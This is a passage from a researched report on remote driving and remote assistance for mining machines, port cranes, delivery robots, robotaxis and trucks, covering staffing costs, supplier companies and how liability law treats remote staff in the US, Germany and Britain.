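After the collision, the mine installed the kind of system it had rejected. A dozer now stops automatically if it comes within 20 meters of the excavator, whether it is driving itself or has a remote driver. Everyone who enters the area must carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 meters.

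A robotaxi company also has one person support several vehicles, but its ADS has to detect obstacles without help. The Wilpinjong collision shows why a remote person responsible for several machines can't take over obstacle detection, since that person may be looking at a different machine.

### Port cranes and their operators

Remote operation can give a crane operator a better view, whereas a remote driver on the road usually sees less than someone in the car. In the cabin of a large quay crane, which moves containers between ship and shore, the operator sits far above the container. At the port of Stockholm Norvik, cameras zoom in on the container and show the area around the crane from several angles. ABB, which supplies such systems, quotes one operator in *Automation and remote crane operations prime new Swedish container terminal* as saying this makes the work more efficient and safer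 for colleagues.

The first remotely operated quay crane to enter commercial service was at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama. According to Holmgren's *Remotely controlled quay cranes*, the project began with a fixed cabin on the crane's leg, where the operator worked with cameras in a familiar setting. The controls later moved to a room in the terminal's offices.

At the Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam, remote operators move containers off the ship. Automated vehicles then carry up to two at a time to storage racks, and automated cranes move them on from there. According to gCaptain, the terminal once handled just under 1,000 containers during a ship's 15-hour visit, then a record for the port. That is about 66 an hour for all the cranes working on the ship.

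Many terminals have automated most of their yards, but quay cranes still rely heavily on manual control, Maritime Professional reported in 2026. At the quay, the ship moves in the water and the load swings in the wind, while a container stack in the yard stays still. ABB's newest system automates more of the crane's movement over the ship, so an operator no longer has to stay with a single crane.

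The evidence on productivity is mixed. GAO, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, found in 2024 that automated equipment at one port worked more slowly than conventional equipment. California's transportation department, Caltrans, found that some terminals had become more efficient while others handled less cargo.

Port operators and others interviewed by GAO agreed that automation can improve safety by separating people from machines. At Norfolk, Virginia, a barrier between visiting trucks and the stacking cranes makes it less likely that a crane will hit a driver, according to S&P Global. The port company DP World says its remotely controlled cranes have reduced the number of people walking around a terminal, Hoist Magazine reports. These are plausible reasons to expect fewer injuries, but they aren't accident rates. Any improvement would also come mainly from separating people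 from machines rather than from how well people operate the cranes remotely.

Crane operators at the Slovenian port of Koper told their employer, Luka Koper, that operating cranes from a control room is physically easier and less stressful than working in a cabin high above the ground.

### Container yards, yard trucks and forklifts

Cranes on rubber tires stack containers in many port yards. A remote operator still controls a crane when it needs a person, but spends less time switching between cranes. Climbing down from one crane and walking to another can take up to 15 minutes, while a remote operator can switch in about 15 seconds, according to Konecranes' *Moving 40 tons smoothly, on the fly*. Over four switches in a shift, that could save almost an hour. Konecranes makes the cranes, so these figures are probably favorable.

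Remote driving could bring similar savings for yard trucks. These trucks move trailers between parking spaces and loading docks, usually over short distances at low speed, and often wait for the next trailer. A remote driver could use those waits to drive a truck at another site. The driver would still have to steer and watch the road whenever a truck was moving, unless the truck also had an ADS.

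Forklifts are harder to separate from people, because warehouse workers often walk through the same aisles. Bissert and colleagues suggest that their wearable stopping device could also be used in warehouses. An employer can require its own staff to wear the device, but a visiting truck driver who gets out to open a trailer may not have one.

### Coco's move away from human pilots

Sidewalk delivery robots work among the public, who have no safety training and aren't fenced off from them. The robots are much lighter than a car and usually travel at about walking pace, so delay on the link matters less and a collision is less likely to cause a serious injury. Their purpose is to avoid sending a courier on a short, low-value trip, rather than to remove someone from an especially dangerous job.

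Coco Robotics, founded in Los Angeles in 2020, began by driving its robots remotely. The chief executive's biography in the company's *We're Building the City of the Future* describes them as "human-piloted". On February 26, 2026, the company launched a new model, Coco 2, which it called "the shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". The company had completed more than 500,000 deliveries by then, according to its press release (Coco Robotics, 2026).

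*Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco 2 operates without remote drivers. Staff still help track congested areas so that the robots can avoid them. When Coco expanded in Washington, D.C., in July, it said that every 10 robots create about one full-time operations job, in work that includes monitoring, maintenance and charging (announcement in Plant Automation Technology). One employee could not steer 10 robots at once, so the ratio fits the claim that people no longer drive them continuously. However, the figure may cover only local jobs, and remote drivers could work in another city.

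*Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026) reports that Coco had built more than 1,000 robots by November 2026. The February press release doesn't say how many of the older robots remain in service, or how often a person still takes over. Coco in 2026 is therefore best described as a company whose newest robots drive themselves, while people still monitor the fleet and do an unknown amount of remote driving.

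It also still needs field crews. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reported that Coco entered the United Kingdom in October 2026, starting in London's Canary Wharf. A local company, Tyred, changes the robots' batteries, cleans and repairs them, and responds to emergencies.

### How often other robots need a driver

Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery service in South Korea, reported that after two years of commercial service in Seoul, its robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). Interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of their original level, and one person could supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three. These changes are consistent, since a person can supervise about eight times as many robots if each needs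 help one-eighth as often.

The remaining 0.8% is 8 meters per kilometer, about the width of a two-lane street, so this small share of the distance could include a trip's most dangerous moment. Rojas says interventions tend to happen at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles. But the headline's claim that staff steer the robots through every crosswalk doesn't fit the Seoul figures well, because a trip with several crossings would take more than 8 meters per kilometer.

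Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, reported in December 2026 that new navigation software had reduced interventions by a third in its early rollout. The software also raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Fewer interventions usually suggest better driving, but collision rates would be needed to show whether the change made the robots safer, because a faster robot has less time to avoid someone.

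### Robots that blocked or struck people

Public reports of sidewalk incidents often leave out who was in control. A widely viewed video showed a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumping into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was driving the robot remotely, and that it got in the man's way because of a safety system meant to predict what pedestrians would do and let them pass.

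At the end of February 2026, a Coco robot crashed into a garden in Los Angeles, pulled up plants and drove away with part of a fence caught in its wheel. Coco had not commented when the local television station KTLA published the story, according to Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*. The robot could have been controlled by a remote driver who missed or ignored the dragging fence, or by software that failed to recognize it.

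On August 31, several Coco robots blocked part of a Chicago sidewalk. The company said an error had caused them to change routes at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This suggests a fleet management problem rather than a remote driver's mistake.

When a robot blocks a sidewalk, someone in a wheelchair may have to go into the road to get past. Bystanders sometimes move the robot themselves. Rojas reports that researchers who studied online videos saw seven pedestrians push stuck robots. A person can push a small robot out of the way, but not a locked car in a traffic lane.

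There are too few of these incidents, and the companies' mileage figures are too general, to compare the safety of remote drivers with that of the robots' software.

### Which conditions carry over to public roads

| Setting | Speed | Who may enter | Network | Possible harm from a collision | What the worker avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | A few miles per hour for dozers; faster for loaders and trucks | Trained workers, often excluded while machines run | Usually the mine's own | Can crush a person even at very low speed | Falling rock, blast fumes, dust and vibration |
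| Container ports | Low when the crane travels; the load may move faster | Staff and visiting truck drivers, often behind barriers | Usually the terminal's own | Can crush a person | Long climbs and work at height |
| Yards and warehouses | Low | Staff and visiting truck drivers | The site's own or a public one | Can crush a person | Noise, weather and repeated climbs |
| Sidewalks | About walking pace; up to 13 mph for Coco 2 on roads | Anyone | Usually public mobile networks | Falls and blocked paths; serious injury is less likely | The delivery trip |
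| Vay's streets | Up to 26 mph, according to NVIDIA in 2024 | Anyone | Public mobile networks | Can kill a pedestrian or cyclist | Travel to and from the car |

Driving slowly also works on public roads, though it somewhat hinders other traffic. A person can also drive only the part a machine can't handle. An operator at the George Fisher mine filled the bucket and let the loader do the rest, much as a Tesla employee may free a stuck robotaxi and return control to the ADS. Automatic stopping is useful in both settings, because Wilpinjong's operator could not watch every dozer and a remote driver on the road may see a hazard too late. On a street, though, the car has to detect people who carry no device.

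A mine can control who enters, train everyone on the site and use a private network. These conditions don't carry over to city roads, where an untrained child might run in front of a vehicle.

Stopping is also less safe on the road. A dozer that loses its connection can usually stay in its strip until someone fixes the problem, as long as other machines keep away. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. For these reasons, a good record on a fenced site, or on a sidewalk at walking pace, is weak evidence of how safe remote driving would be on a city street.

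Coco 2 will be more like a road vehicle, because it can use streets and bike lanes where the law allows. At its top speed of 13 miles per hour, it has more than 10 times the kinetic energy it has at a brisk walking pace of 4 miles per hour. It also has to share the road with much heavier vehicles, and Jones expects distracted drivers to cause some accidents.

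## Staffing costs and the companies that sell remote driving

Mines can justify a full-time remote driver for a single machine because remote driving keeps a worker out of danger. On ordinary streets, the case for remote driving depends mostly on cost, and much of that cost is the remote drivers' pay.

### Vehicles and miles per person

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles of driving a week. The company treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but these figures allow an estimate:

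- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents = 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = 340 miles per agent-hour

A remote driver controls one car at a time, so at an average of 20 miles per hour, each driver covers at most 20 miles in an hour of work. Waymo's cars cover 17 times that distance per agent-hour.

Each agent supports fewer than 43 moving cars on average, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. If Waymo's cars also average 20 miles per hour, driving four million miles a week takes 200,000 hours. About 1,190 cars would then be moving on average, or 17 per agent. The ratio would be higher on a busy evening and lower before dawn.

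Neither ratio measures how often the cars need help, but together they put an upper limit on how much help the cars could be getting. At 340 miles per agent-hour, agents have less than 11 seconds for each mile driven. A mile takes three minutes at 20 miles per hour, so agents could be helping a car for at most about 6% of its driving time, even if they never paused between requests. Cruise's 2023 figure of 2 to 4% would be below that limit. Waymo's true share could be far lower. If each car needed five seconds of help every 10 miles, an agent would be busy for less than three minutes an hour.

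Averages also hide the peaks that determine how many agents a company needs. During the San Francisco power outage, more than 1,500 cars stalled. Seventy agents would have had more than 20 stalled cars each, even if the rest of the fleet had needed no help.

The February ratio may already be out of date. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Waymo was scaling toward 20,000 vehicles by November. At 43 vehicles per agent, a fleet of that size would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because requests per mile have been falling.

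### What the difference costs

The next table compares Waymo's staffing with the staffing needed if remote drivers drove all of the same four million miles. It assumes a 40-hour week and an invented labor cost of $30 an hour for both jobs.

| | Remote assistance at Waymo | Remote driving at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty, on average | 70 | 1,190 |
| Full-time jobs, before breaks and vacations | about 290 | 5,000 |
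| Staff time per ride | 1.8 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Labor cost per mile | 9 cents | $1.50 |

The comparison makes remote driving look better than it is, because it assumes that remote drivers never wait for their next car, whereas Waymo's 70 agents include those waiting for a request. It also leaves out field crews, which both kinds of fleet need.

Breaks add to the cost of either model. In the letters published with Interiano's, May Mobility says its agents take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. An agent on shift from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. actively works for 6 hours and 55 minutes, so the company needs about 19% more staff time than the hours it covers. A remote driver, who has to watch the road constantly, would probably need at least as much rest.

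Remote driving saves money on the car by avoiding the expensive sensors and computers that an ADS needs. Amit Rosenzweig founded and runs Ottopia, an Israeli company that sells software for both remote assistance and remote driving. He argues in Automotive Industries' *Ottopia's CEO Unveils Groundbreaking Teleoperations Partnerships and the Future of Automotive Innovation* (2024) that remote driving can provide driverless trips in mass-produced cars without adding to the cost of their parts.

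Which model is cheaper therefore depends on how much the car drives. A Waymo averages about 1,330 miles a week. At the invented wage, replacing a remote driver with an ADS and occasional advice would save about $98,000 per car a year, which could help pay for the car's sensors. A private owner who used a remote driver for 10 miles a week would spend only $780 a year on the driver's time, so an ADS would have to be very cheap to be worth buying.

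### How Vay needs fewer drivers

Vay uses remote drivers only while its rental cars are empty, which eases the constraint of one driver per car. Its staffing therefore depends on the number of rentals and hardly on their length. 105.7 Maxima reports that customers take cars as far as the Grand Canyon and the Hoover Dam. Others drive to the supermarket and leave the car outside while they shop. If a remote driver stayed at the wheel for the whole rental, Vay would have to pay the driver for all of that time.

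If a delivery and a collection each take 10 minutes, a remote driver can serve up to three rentals an hour, however long customers keep the cars. Vay averaged about 160 rentals a day in the nine months to April 2026. If every customer had used both delivery and collection, the driving would have taken about 53 hours a day. That would have required fewer than three remote drivers at work on average during the hours Vay offers these services.

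In practice, the company needs more than that, because customers' requests do not arrive at even intervals. Before the company's recent expansion, customers could wait as long as 30 minutes, according to 105.7 Maxima.

In October 2026, the carmaker Kia began a trial of the same division of work in Pangyo Techno Valley, South Korea, with the car-sharing company Socar, the telecommunications company KT and SUM, a startup that develops automated driving. Remote drivers bring Kia's PV5 electric vans to customers and return the vans to a depot for charging and servicing, according to TechRadar's *Kia's remotely-operated car-sharing trial takes the pain out of parking*.

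### What the suppliers sell

Remote support for a fleet requires equipment in the vehicles, software to carry video and commands over the network, stations for the staff, and the staff themselves. Few suppliers provide all of these.

Ottopia concentrates on the software. Rosenzweig told Automotive Industries that the company relies on Hyundai Mobis, a car parts manufacturer, for vehicle hardware and on T-Systems, an information technology company, to run operations centers. Ottopia also offers a week-long course for remote staff, which it adapts to each customer. Motional, by comparison, spends roughly 60 days training its assistance agents, though Ottopia's customers may add training of their own.

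Motional chose Ottopia in 2021 to help provide remote assistance for its planned robotaxis, according to Auto Futures. Suppliers can sell much the same video and network technology for remote assistance and remote driving, because remote assistance agents also need a clear and recent picture.

DriveU.auto, which grew out of the video transmission company LiveU, sells mainly the network layer. Its software sends video over several cellular connections at once and adjusts the compression as their quality changes. Customers can supply their own hardware. The presentation *Superior Connectivity for Teleoperation of Robots & Autonomous Vehicles* (Elinav, January 2025) lists Coco, Serve Robotics, the shuttle maker EasyMile, the truck company Gatik, the parts manufacturer DENSO and some unnamed robotaxi companies as customers.

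Elinav divides remote support into six levels, from direct driving to supervision, and gives a sample latency for each, such as 100 milliseconds for direct driving and 300 for supervision. In an imagined journey that uses most of the levels, a truck drives unsupervised 99% of the time, but a person controls it closely while it reverses at a logistics center, starts its merge onto a highway, gives it waypoints around something unexpected and helps it enter an intersection. The highway merge is the most ambitious use, since Vay and Tesla restrict remote driving to low speeds.

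The presentation also reports that DriveU.auto's customers were using its system for more than 140 hours a day in total, a rare figure for the size of this market. That equals about six vehicles in use around the clock, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts. Coco alone needed many remotely driven trips at the time, so either most customers used the system lightly or the count left out some of its use.

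The company has since moved beyond connectivity. DriveU.auto's *Autonomous Terminal Tractor Retrofit Kit* advertises equipment that automates a port's existing tractors, with remote human pilots to support them. This brings its business closer to that of Fernride, a Munich company founded in 2019.

Fernride added sensors, cameras and software to trucks at logistics hubs so that people could support them remotely. It raised €75 million in total, including €18 million in September 2025 for a move into military logistics, according to *Quantum Systems buys autonomous trucking startup Fernride following pivot to defence* (Sraders, 2025). Three months later, the German drone maker Quantum Systems bought the company.

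FERNRIDE (2025) presented its sale to Quantum Systems as a way to speed up its expansion in European defense. But Lunden (2025), in *Quantum Systems picks up Fernride to move into autonomous land vehicles*, reports that Fernride had run out of money, laid off half its staff and sought a buyer. Lunden cites the newspaper Handelsblatt for a price in the low double-digit millions, far below the $145 million at which investors had valued Fernride that September. Quantum Systems said it would keep the port and trucking business. Its May 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Purchasing Manager (m/f/d)* (2026), still describes Fernride's product as automation combined with human guidance, but the job includes managing suppliers in Ukraine and Poland.

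| Company | Main product | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ottopia | Software and training for remote driving and assistance | Active; sells to civilian and military customers |
| DriveU.auto | Network software; kits for port tractors | Active; sells to civilian and military customers |
| Fernride | Kits and software for trucks in ports and yards | Part of Quantum Systems since December 2025 |
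| Vay | Rental cars; driving stations and network software for Kodiak | Active and expanding in Las Vegas |
| Phantom Auto | Remote driving of cars, then forklifts and yard trucks | Closed in March 2024 |

### Phantom Auto, 2017 to 2024

Phantom Auto tried to build a large business from remote driving alone. Shai Magzimof and Elliot Katz founded the company in 2017. In January 2018, it demonstrated a car on public streets in Las Vegas, driven remotely from Mountain View, California.

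Phantom Auto's first intended customers were companies developing driverless cars, which would need someone to take over when the software could not proceed. By June 2018, it had announced deals with three European firms and was close to others with carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing services, according to *Why Self-Driving Car Companies Are Eyeing This Remote Driving Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

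Phantom Auto later turned to forklifts and yard trucks. Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down* describes how a remote driver could operate a forklift from an office or home with a joystick, pedals and a computer. Cameras and microphones let the driver see and hear the warehouse. The driver could switch to a forklift in another warehouse with one click, so a company could pay one person to cover several sites during their quiet periods. A warehouse that kept its forklifts busy all day would not save money this way, because each forklift would still need its own driver.

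Phantom Auto raised about $95 million from investors including Bessemer Venture Partners, Maniv Mobility and OurCrowd, according to CTech. LayoffCheck's *Phantom Auto Layoffs* puts the total at $86 million and dates the company's closure to March 12, 2024. All roughly 100 employees lost their jobs.

Magzimof wrote on LinkedIn that various factors contributed to the decision, "including market conditions and insufficient funding". LayoffCheck adds that a last attempt to raise money failed. Neither account explains why investors and customers were unwilling to provide more money.

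Loot Drop's *Phantom Auto*, an entry on a website about failed startups, argues that the company failed because it built infrastructure for an industry that did not grow as large or as soon as expected. This is a plausible guess about its first business, since few driverless cars were on the road in 2018. It explains its later warehouse business less well, because warehouses already had forklifts and drivers, so Phantom Auto could sell to them without waiting for anyone to perfect an ADS.

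Labor costs may be another cause, though no published account confirms this. A warehouse that bought remote driving still had to pay a driver, as well as pay for the equipment and the network. It had little to gain unless the driver could operate other forklifts while waiting, or the warehouse had trouble hiring locally.

Phantom Auto's size also made it vulnerable, because the few contracts that can sustain a small supplier would not support 100 employees. Ottopia has 35 employees and has raised $26.5 million, according to Startupim's *Ottopia*, and DriveU.auto had $4 million in funding when it announced itself. But funding could not have been the only difference, because Fernride also raised a large sum and nearly failed.

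### Why suppliers turned to defense

Military customers have helped keep some of these companies in business. Rosenzweig told The Jerusalem Post that Ottopia's main focus had been commercial robotaxis with Hyundai until October 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, the research arm of Israel's defense ministry asked the company to help automate as much as possible. Ottopia (2024) later announced a multimillion-dollar agreement with an Asian company to equip more than 50 driverless vehicles for a military. DriveU.auto's *Teleoperation for Defense* advertises a system that the Israeli military already uses.

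Armies, like mines, have a safety reason to pay for remote driving, since it can keep soldiers away from explosives. Contracts with armies and mines show that suppliers can earn money where driving is dangerous, but they are poor evidence of demand on city streets, where a fleet has to compete on price.

### Remote driving as part of Kodiak's trucks

Kodiak, an American company that develops driverless trucks, uses Vay's technology to add remote driving to its trucks' ADS. The companies began working together in 2024, when Kodiak's trucks started making driverless deliveries for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico (Korosec, 2025, *Kodiak is using Vay's remote driving tech in its self-driving trucks*). They announced the partnership in June 2025.

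Kodiak calls the feature "Assisted Autonomy". The ADS drives most of the route, and a person can take control in certain low-speed situations. Vay's examples in the announcement are starting and finishing a trip at a customer's site and responding to a police officer's hand signals. Kodiak bought Vay's driving stations and the software that links them to the trucks. The person at the station sees almost all the way around the truck.

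People who drive Kodiak's trucks remotely must hold a commercial driver's license. They are Kodiak's drivers according to Vay's announcement, but Vay's according to 105.7 Maxima. Supplying drivers would require Vay to hire more people as its customer grows, while selling stations brings in money without adding to its payroll. The announcement is the more direct source, so Vay is probably selling the equipment and software but not supplying the drivers.

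EVMagz reports that the remote driver gives directional input while Kodiak's system keeps overall command. This resembles shared control, which still counts as remote driving. But a hand signal doesn't always require remote driving. If an officer waves the truck forward along its planned route, an agent could tell the ADS what the gesture means. Remote steering is useful when the officer directs the truck somewhere the ADS will not plan to go.

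Like Vay's rentals, this arrangement requires a remote driver for only a small part of each trip. The customer drives the rest at Vay, and the ADS does at Kodiak. Suppose a truck travels 200 miles at 60 miles per hour and needs a remote driver for five minutes at each end. The driver is needed for 10 minutes of the 210-minute trip, so one driver could in theory support 21 trucks. If several trucks arrived at the same time, some would have to wait, but a truck waiting at a customer's gate is less of a problem than one stopped in traffic.

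Kodiak also avoided the cost of developing its own stations. Don Burnette, its founder and chief executive, said buying from Vay was better than "recreating the wheel" and would help Kodiak expand faster.

### A stopgap or a lasting service

Remote driving can be seen as a stopgap until the ADS improves, and much of the evidence from individual companies supports this view. Coco's newest sidewalk robots no longer rely on remote drivers, and the George Fisher mine automated the bucket loading that people used to do. Waymo's falling rate of requests suggests that remote assistance is following a similar course.

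Rosenzweig's predictions have also fared poorly so far. In 2024, he told Automotive Industries that autonomy was "simply not ready for urban chaos" and that remote driving would provide driverless trips in cities, but by February 2026 Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week. Part of his argument applied only to cars that ordinary consumers can afford. That part may still hold, because a robotaxi can spread the cost of its sensors over many more rides than a privately owned car can. But he reported that carmakers expected hundreds of thousands of mass-produced cars to have remote driving features within four years. About 18 months remain, and Vay's fleet of 175 cars and Kia's trial are tiny by comparison.

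The other reading is that automation will always leave some situations to people. Burnette argues that however mature an ADS becomes, some scenarios will benefit from human help, "if only as a backup". He was announcing a product built on that idea, but Tesla's use of remote driving as a last resort suggests that other companies see the same need. In *Vay's Hybrid Human-Remote Opportunity*, the investment research firm Sacra expects remote driving to spread through tasks such as parking, moving cars around depots and handling unusual cases, and so to support robotaxi fleets rather than compete with them. Sacra also reports that Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, invested $60 million in Vay in November 2025 and could pay up to $410 million more.

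The two readings partly describe different quantities, since automation can reduce the help each vehicle needs while the total grows. If Waymo's fleet expanded from 3,000 vehicles to 20,000, the need for help per vehicle would have to fall by 85% to keep the total the same. A similar calculation applies to any truck company that uses remote driving at the ends of its trips.

Remote driving seems more likely to be a stopgap for whole trips with passengers on board. A remote driver costs about as much per hour as a driver in the car, so the cost per mile cannot fall much while each car needs one. Remote driving is more likely to last for short tasks, such as delivering an empty rental car or guiding a truck through a customer's yard, because a few minutes of work can support hours of travel.

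A lasting need for remote support might not sustain many suppliers. Zoox and May Mobility use their own remote assistance tools, Tesla relies entirely on its own employees, and Waymo hires outside vendors for its agents in the Philippines but supervises them directly. The largest fleets, which have the most to spend on remote support, also have the most reason to develop it themselves.

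## Who answers in law for what the vehicle does

A single remotely supported trip can involve a carmaker, a software developer, an operating company and a vendor that employs the remote staff. If the car hurts someone, the law has to determine which of them is responsible, and four issues that people often confuse need to be settled separately.

Authority to act is the right to give the vehicle an instruction. An assistance agent and a police officer who orders a car to move both have some authority, but using it does not make either of them the driver. The legal status of driver determines who must hold a license and obey the traffic code, and who gets the ticket for a violation. Civil liability determines who pays an injured person, and it often falls on an employer or insurer that made no mistake. Criminal liability determines whom the state can punish, and for serious offenses it usually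 requires personal fault.

Waymo has testified that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Even if accurate, this establishes only who has authority over the driving. It doesn't settle who pays a person the car injures, or whether a prosecutor could charge an agent who answered without looking at the screen.

### Remote drivers and assistants in California

California's definitions follow J3016 closely, though the California DMV calls an assistance agent a "remote assistant". A remote assistant may also alert the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A person who watches a moving car and tells its ADS when to stop could therefore be a remote assistant in California, but would be a remote driver under BSI's definition.

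The state asks much more of remote drivers. The table gives the requirements in its testing rules.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | One for each person | None |
| License | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone, no conviction for driving under the influence in 10 years | No requirement |
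| Training | Certification for each driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it | No equivalent requirement |

Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the same limits on working hours as other truckers. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in California must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day.

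The lighter rules for assistants make sense where the ADS can catch a mistake, but they are harder to justify where the car relies on the assistant's interpretation of a scene, as it apparently did in the school bus case. In California, an assistant who answers questions about school buses could have several recent speeding convictions, as long as their license is still valid.

The DMV told the committee that it accepts foreign licenses, so remote assistants and remote drivers may both currently work abroad. The governor signed a law on September 30, 2026, that will change this for remote drivers. From July 1, 2028, they must be in the United States and hold a license of the right class that is valid in California, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

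The legislature's stated reason was that a foreign location may increase latency. The legislature also wrote in its findings that people "providing remote input" should be in the country. That would include assistance agents, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. In June the bill still applied the rule to both, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had objected to an early draft because it covered both jobs despite the "vast differences" between them.

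The final version is easier to defend on grounds of latency, which matters much less to agents than to remote drivers. But an investigator can also question a witness in Michigan more easily than one in the Philippines, and a court can more easily compel the one in Michigan to testify. This is as much a reason to want agents in the country as remote drivers, though the findings don't include it. Waymo's Philippine agents can continue to advise cars in California after 2028 unless the state changes its rules again.

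SB 1246 also defines a remote driver as someone who performs the "dynamic driving task fallback", without mentioning the ordinary driving task. Read literally, that would exclude a person who drives a car remotely from the start of a trip, when nothing has failed. However, this definition is in a different chapter from the rule on location, so the DMV's broader definition will probably apply to that rule.

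### Tickets, insurance and passengers in California

When an ADS breaks a traffic law in California, a police officer can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation points out that the notice carries no set penalty, while a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their license. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the manufacturer to report its own violation.

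The notice applies only when a vehicle is in "autonomous mode", with the ADS performing the driving task. The California DMV's other category, "conventional mode", requires a driver physically in the driver's seat, so a remotely driven car fits neither. The person at the station probably still counts as the driver, although this isn't stated directly in the rules. The DMV defines a driver as whoever drives or is in actual physical control when the car isn't in autonomous mode, and that definition doesn't mention a seat. An ordinary ticket would then go to the remote driver.

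Before testing, a company must show that it can pay court judgments of up to $5 million for deaths, injuries and property damage. It can do so with insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself. The requirement helps ensure that money is available but doesn't make the company liable for every crash.

None of these rules would cover Vay's present cars, which have no ADS.

The CPUC largely leaves the regulation of remote staff to the DMV. Its driverless pilot program requires companies to meet the DMV's remote operator requirements (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). That document, a proposed decision by one of the commissioners, covers five subjects, including airports and the return of suspended permits, but not remote driving.

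The CPUC would still have some control over a robotaxi company that wanted to drive passengers remotely. A company must submit an updated passenger safety plan before making any change that materially affects the current plan, and replacing the ADS with a remote driver would almost certainly be such a change. The commission also suspends a company's authority to carry passengers if the DMV suspends the company's permit. But the commission's jurisdiction covers the paid transport of people, so it probably wouldn't cover the delivery of an empty rental car.

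### Nevada and the handover at the curb

Vay's service in Las Vegas depends on much older law. Nevada's traffic code, like many others in the United States, defines a driver as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle. A Vay remote driver fits this definition because they control the steering and brakes, though its drafters presumably had someone inside the car in mind. Nevada's separate laws on autonomous vehicles are written for vehicles that drive themselves, so a remote driver appears to need only an ordinary driver's license by law. Vay's requirement of two years of professional experience is company policy.

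Under Nevada law, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work. If a remote driver employed by Vay carelessly hits someone, the injured person can sue both the driver and Vay, but Vay is more likely to have the money to pay damages.

This changes when the customer takes the wheel and becomes the driver. The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, protects rental companies from paying for a customer's crash merely because they own the car. It doesn't protect them from claims over their own negligence, such as poor maintenance. The time of the handover can therefore determine whether Vay or its customer pays for a crash near the delivery point, so Vay's record of that time matters.

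### Texas and the owner of the driving system

Under a Texas law enacted in 2017, the owner of an ADS counts as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, wherever the owner is. The law also treats the ADS as licensed to drive.

In the Austin school bus case, this provision points to Waymo as the operator, not the agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer. But it applies only to compliance with traffic laws, so a child hurt by a passing car would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

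The rule works less well when a person steers remotely. Tesla reported its ADS as "verified engaged" in the two Austin crashes in which an employee was driving remotely. If that was true at the moment of impact, Tesla was the operator under Texas traffic law even though its employee was steering. If the system had already handed over control, the employee was probably the operator. One entry in a vehicle's log could therefore determine who receives a ticket, and the company writes the software that makes the entry.

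### Technical supervision and remote driving in Germany

Germany has separate rules for the two models. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have "technical supervision", defined as a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes. When the vehicle signals that it can't continue on its own, the supervisor evaluates the situation and may approve an alternative maneuver. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, and contact any passengers if the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.

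The supervisor's role under German rules is close to remote assistance as Motional practices it. The supervisor isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The rules expect technical training as well as a driver's license, a requirement California doesn't make of remote assistants.

The ordinance of December 2025, which began as a five-year trial, treats people who steer from a distance as drivers. A remote driver in Hamburg therefore has a driver's duties, such as staying sober and adjusting speed to the conditions. A technical supervisor has a separate list of duties, most of which begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

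The distinction matters less to a person the vehicle injures. Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at their own expense, must pay for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A driver, including a remote driver, must also pay unless they can show they were not at fault. To claim against a technical supervisor, an injured person would have to prove negligence. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too.

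Neither role gives immunity from prosecution. Negligently injuring someone is a crime in Germany whether or not the person responsible was driving, so a supervisor who carelessly approved a dangerous maneuver could face charges.

### Self-driving companies and remote drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorized vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a trip doesn't require anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also detect problems and respond to them. Assistance agents would normally work for that operator.

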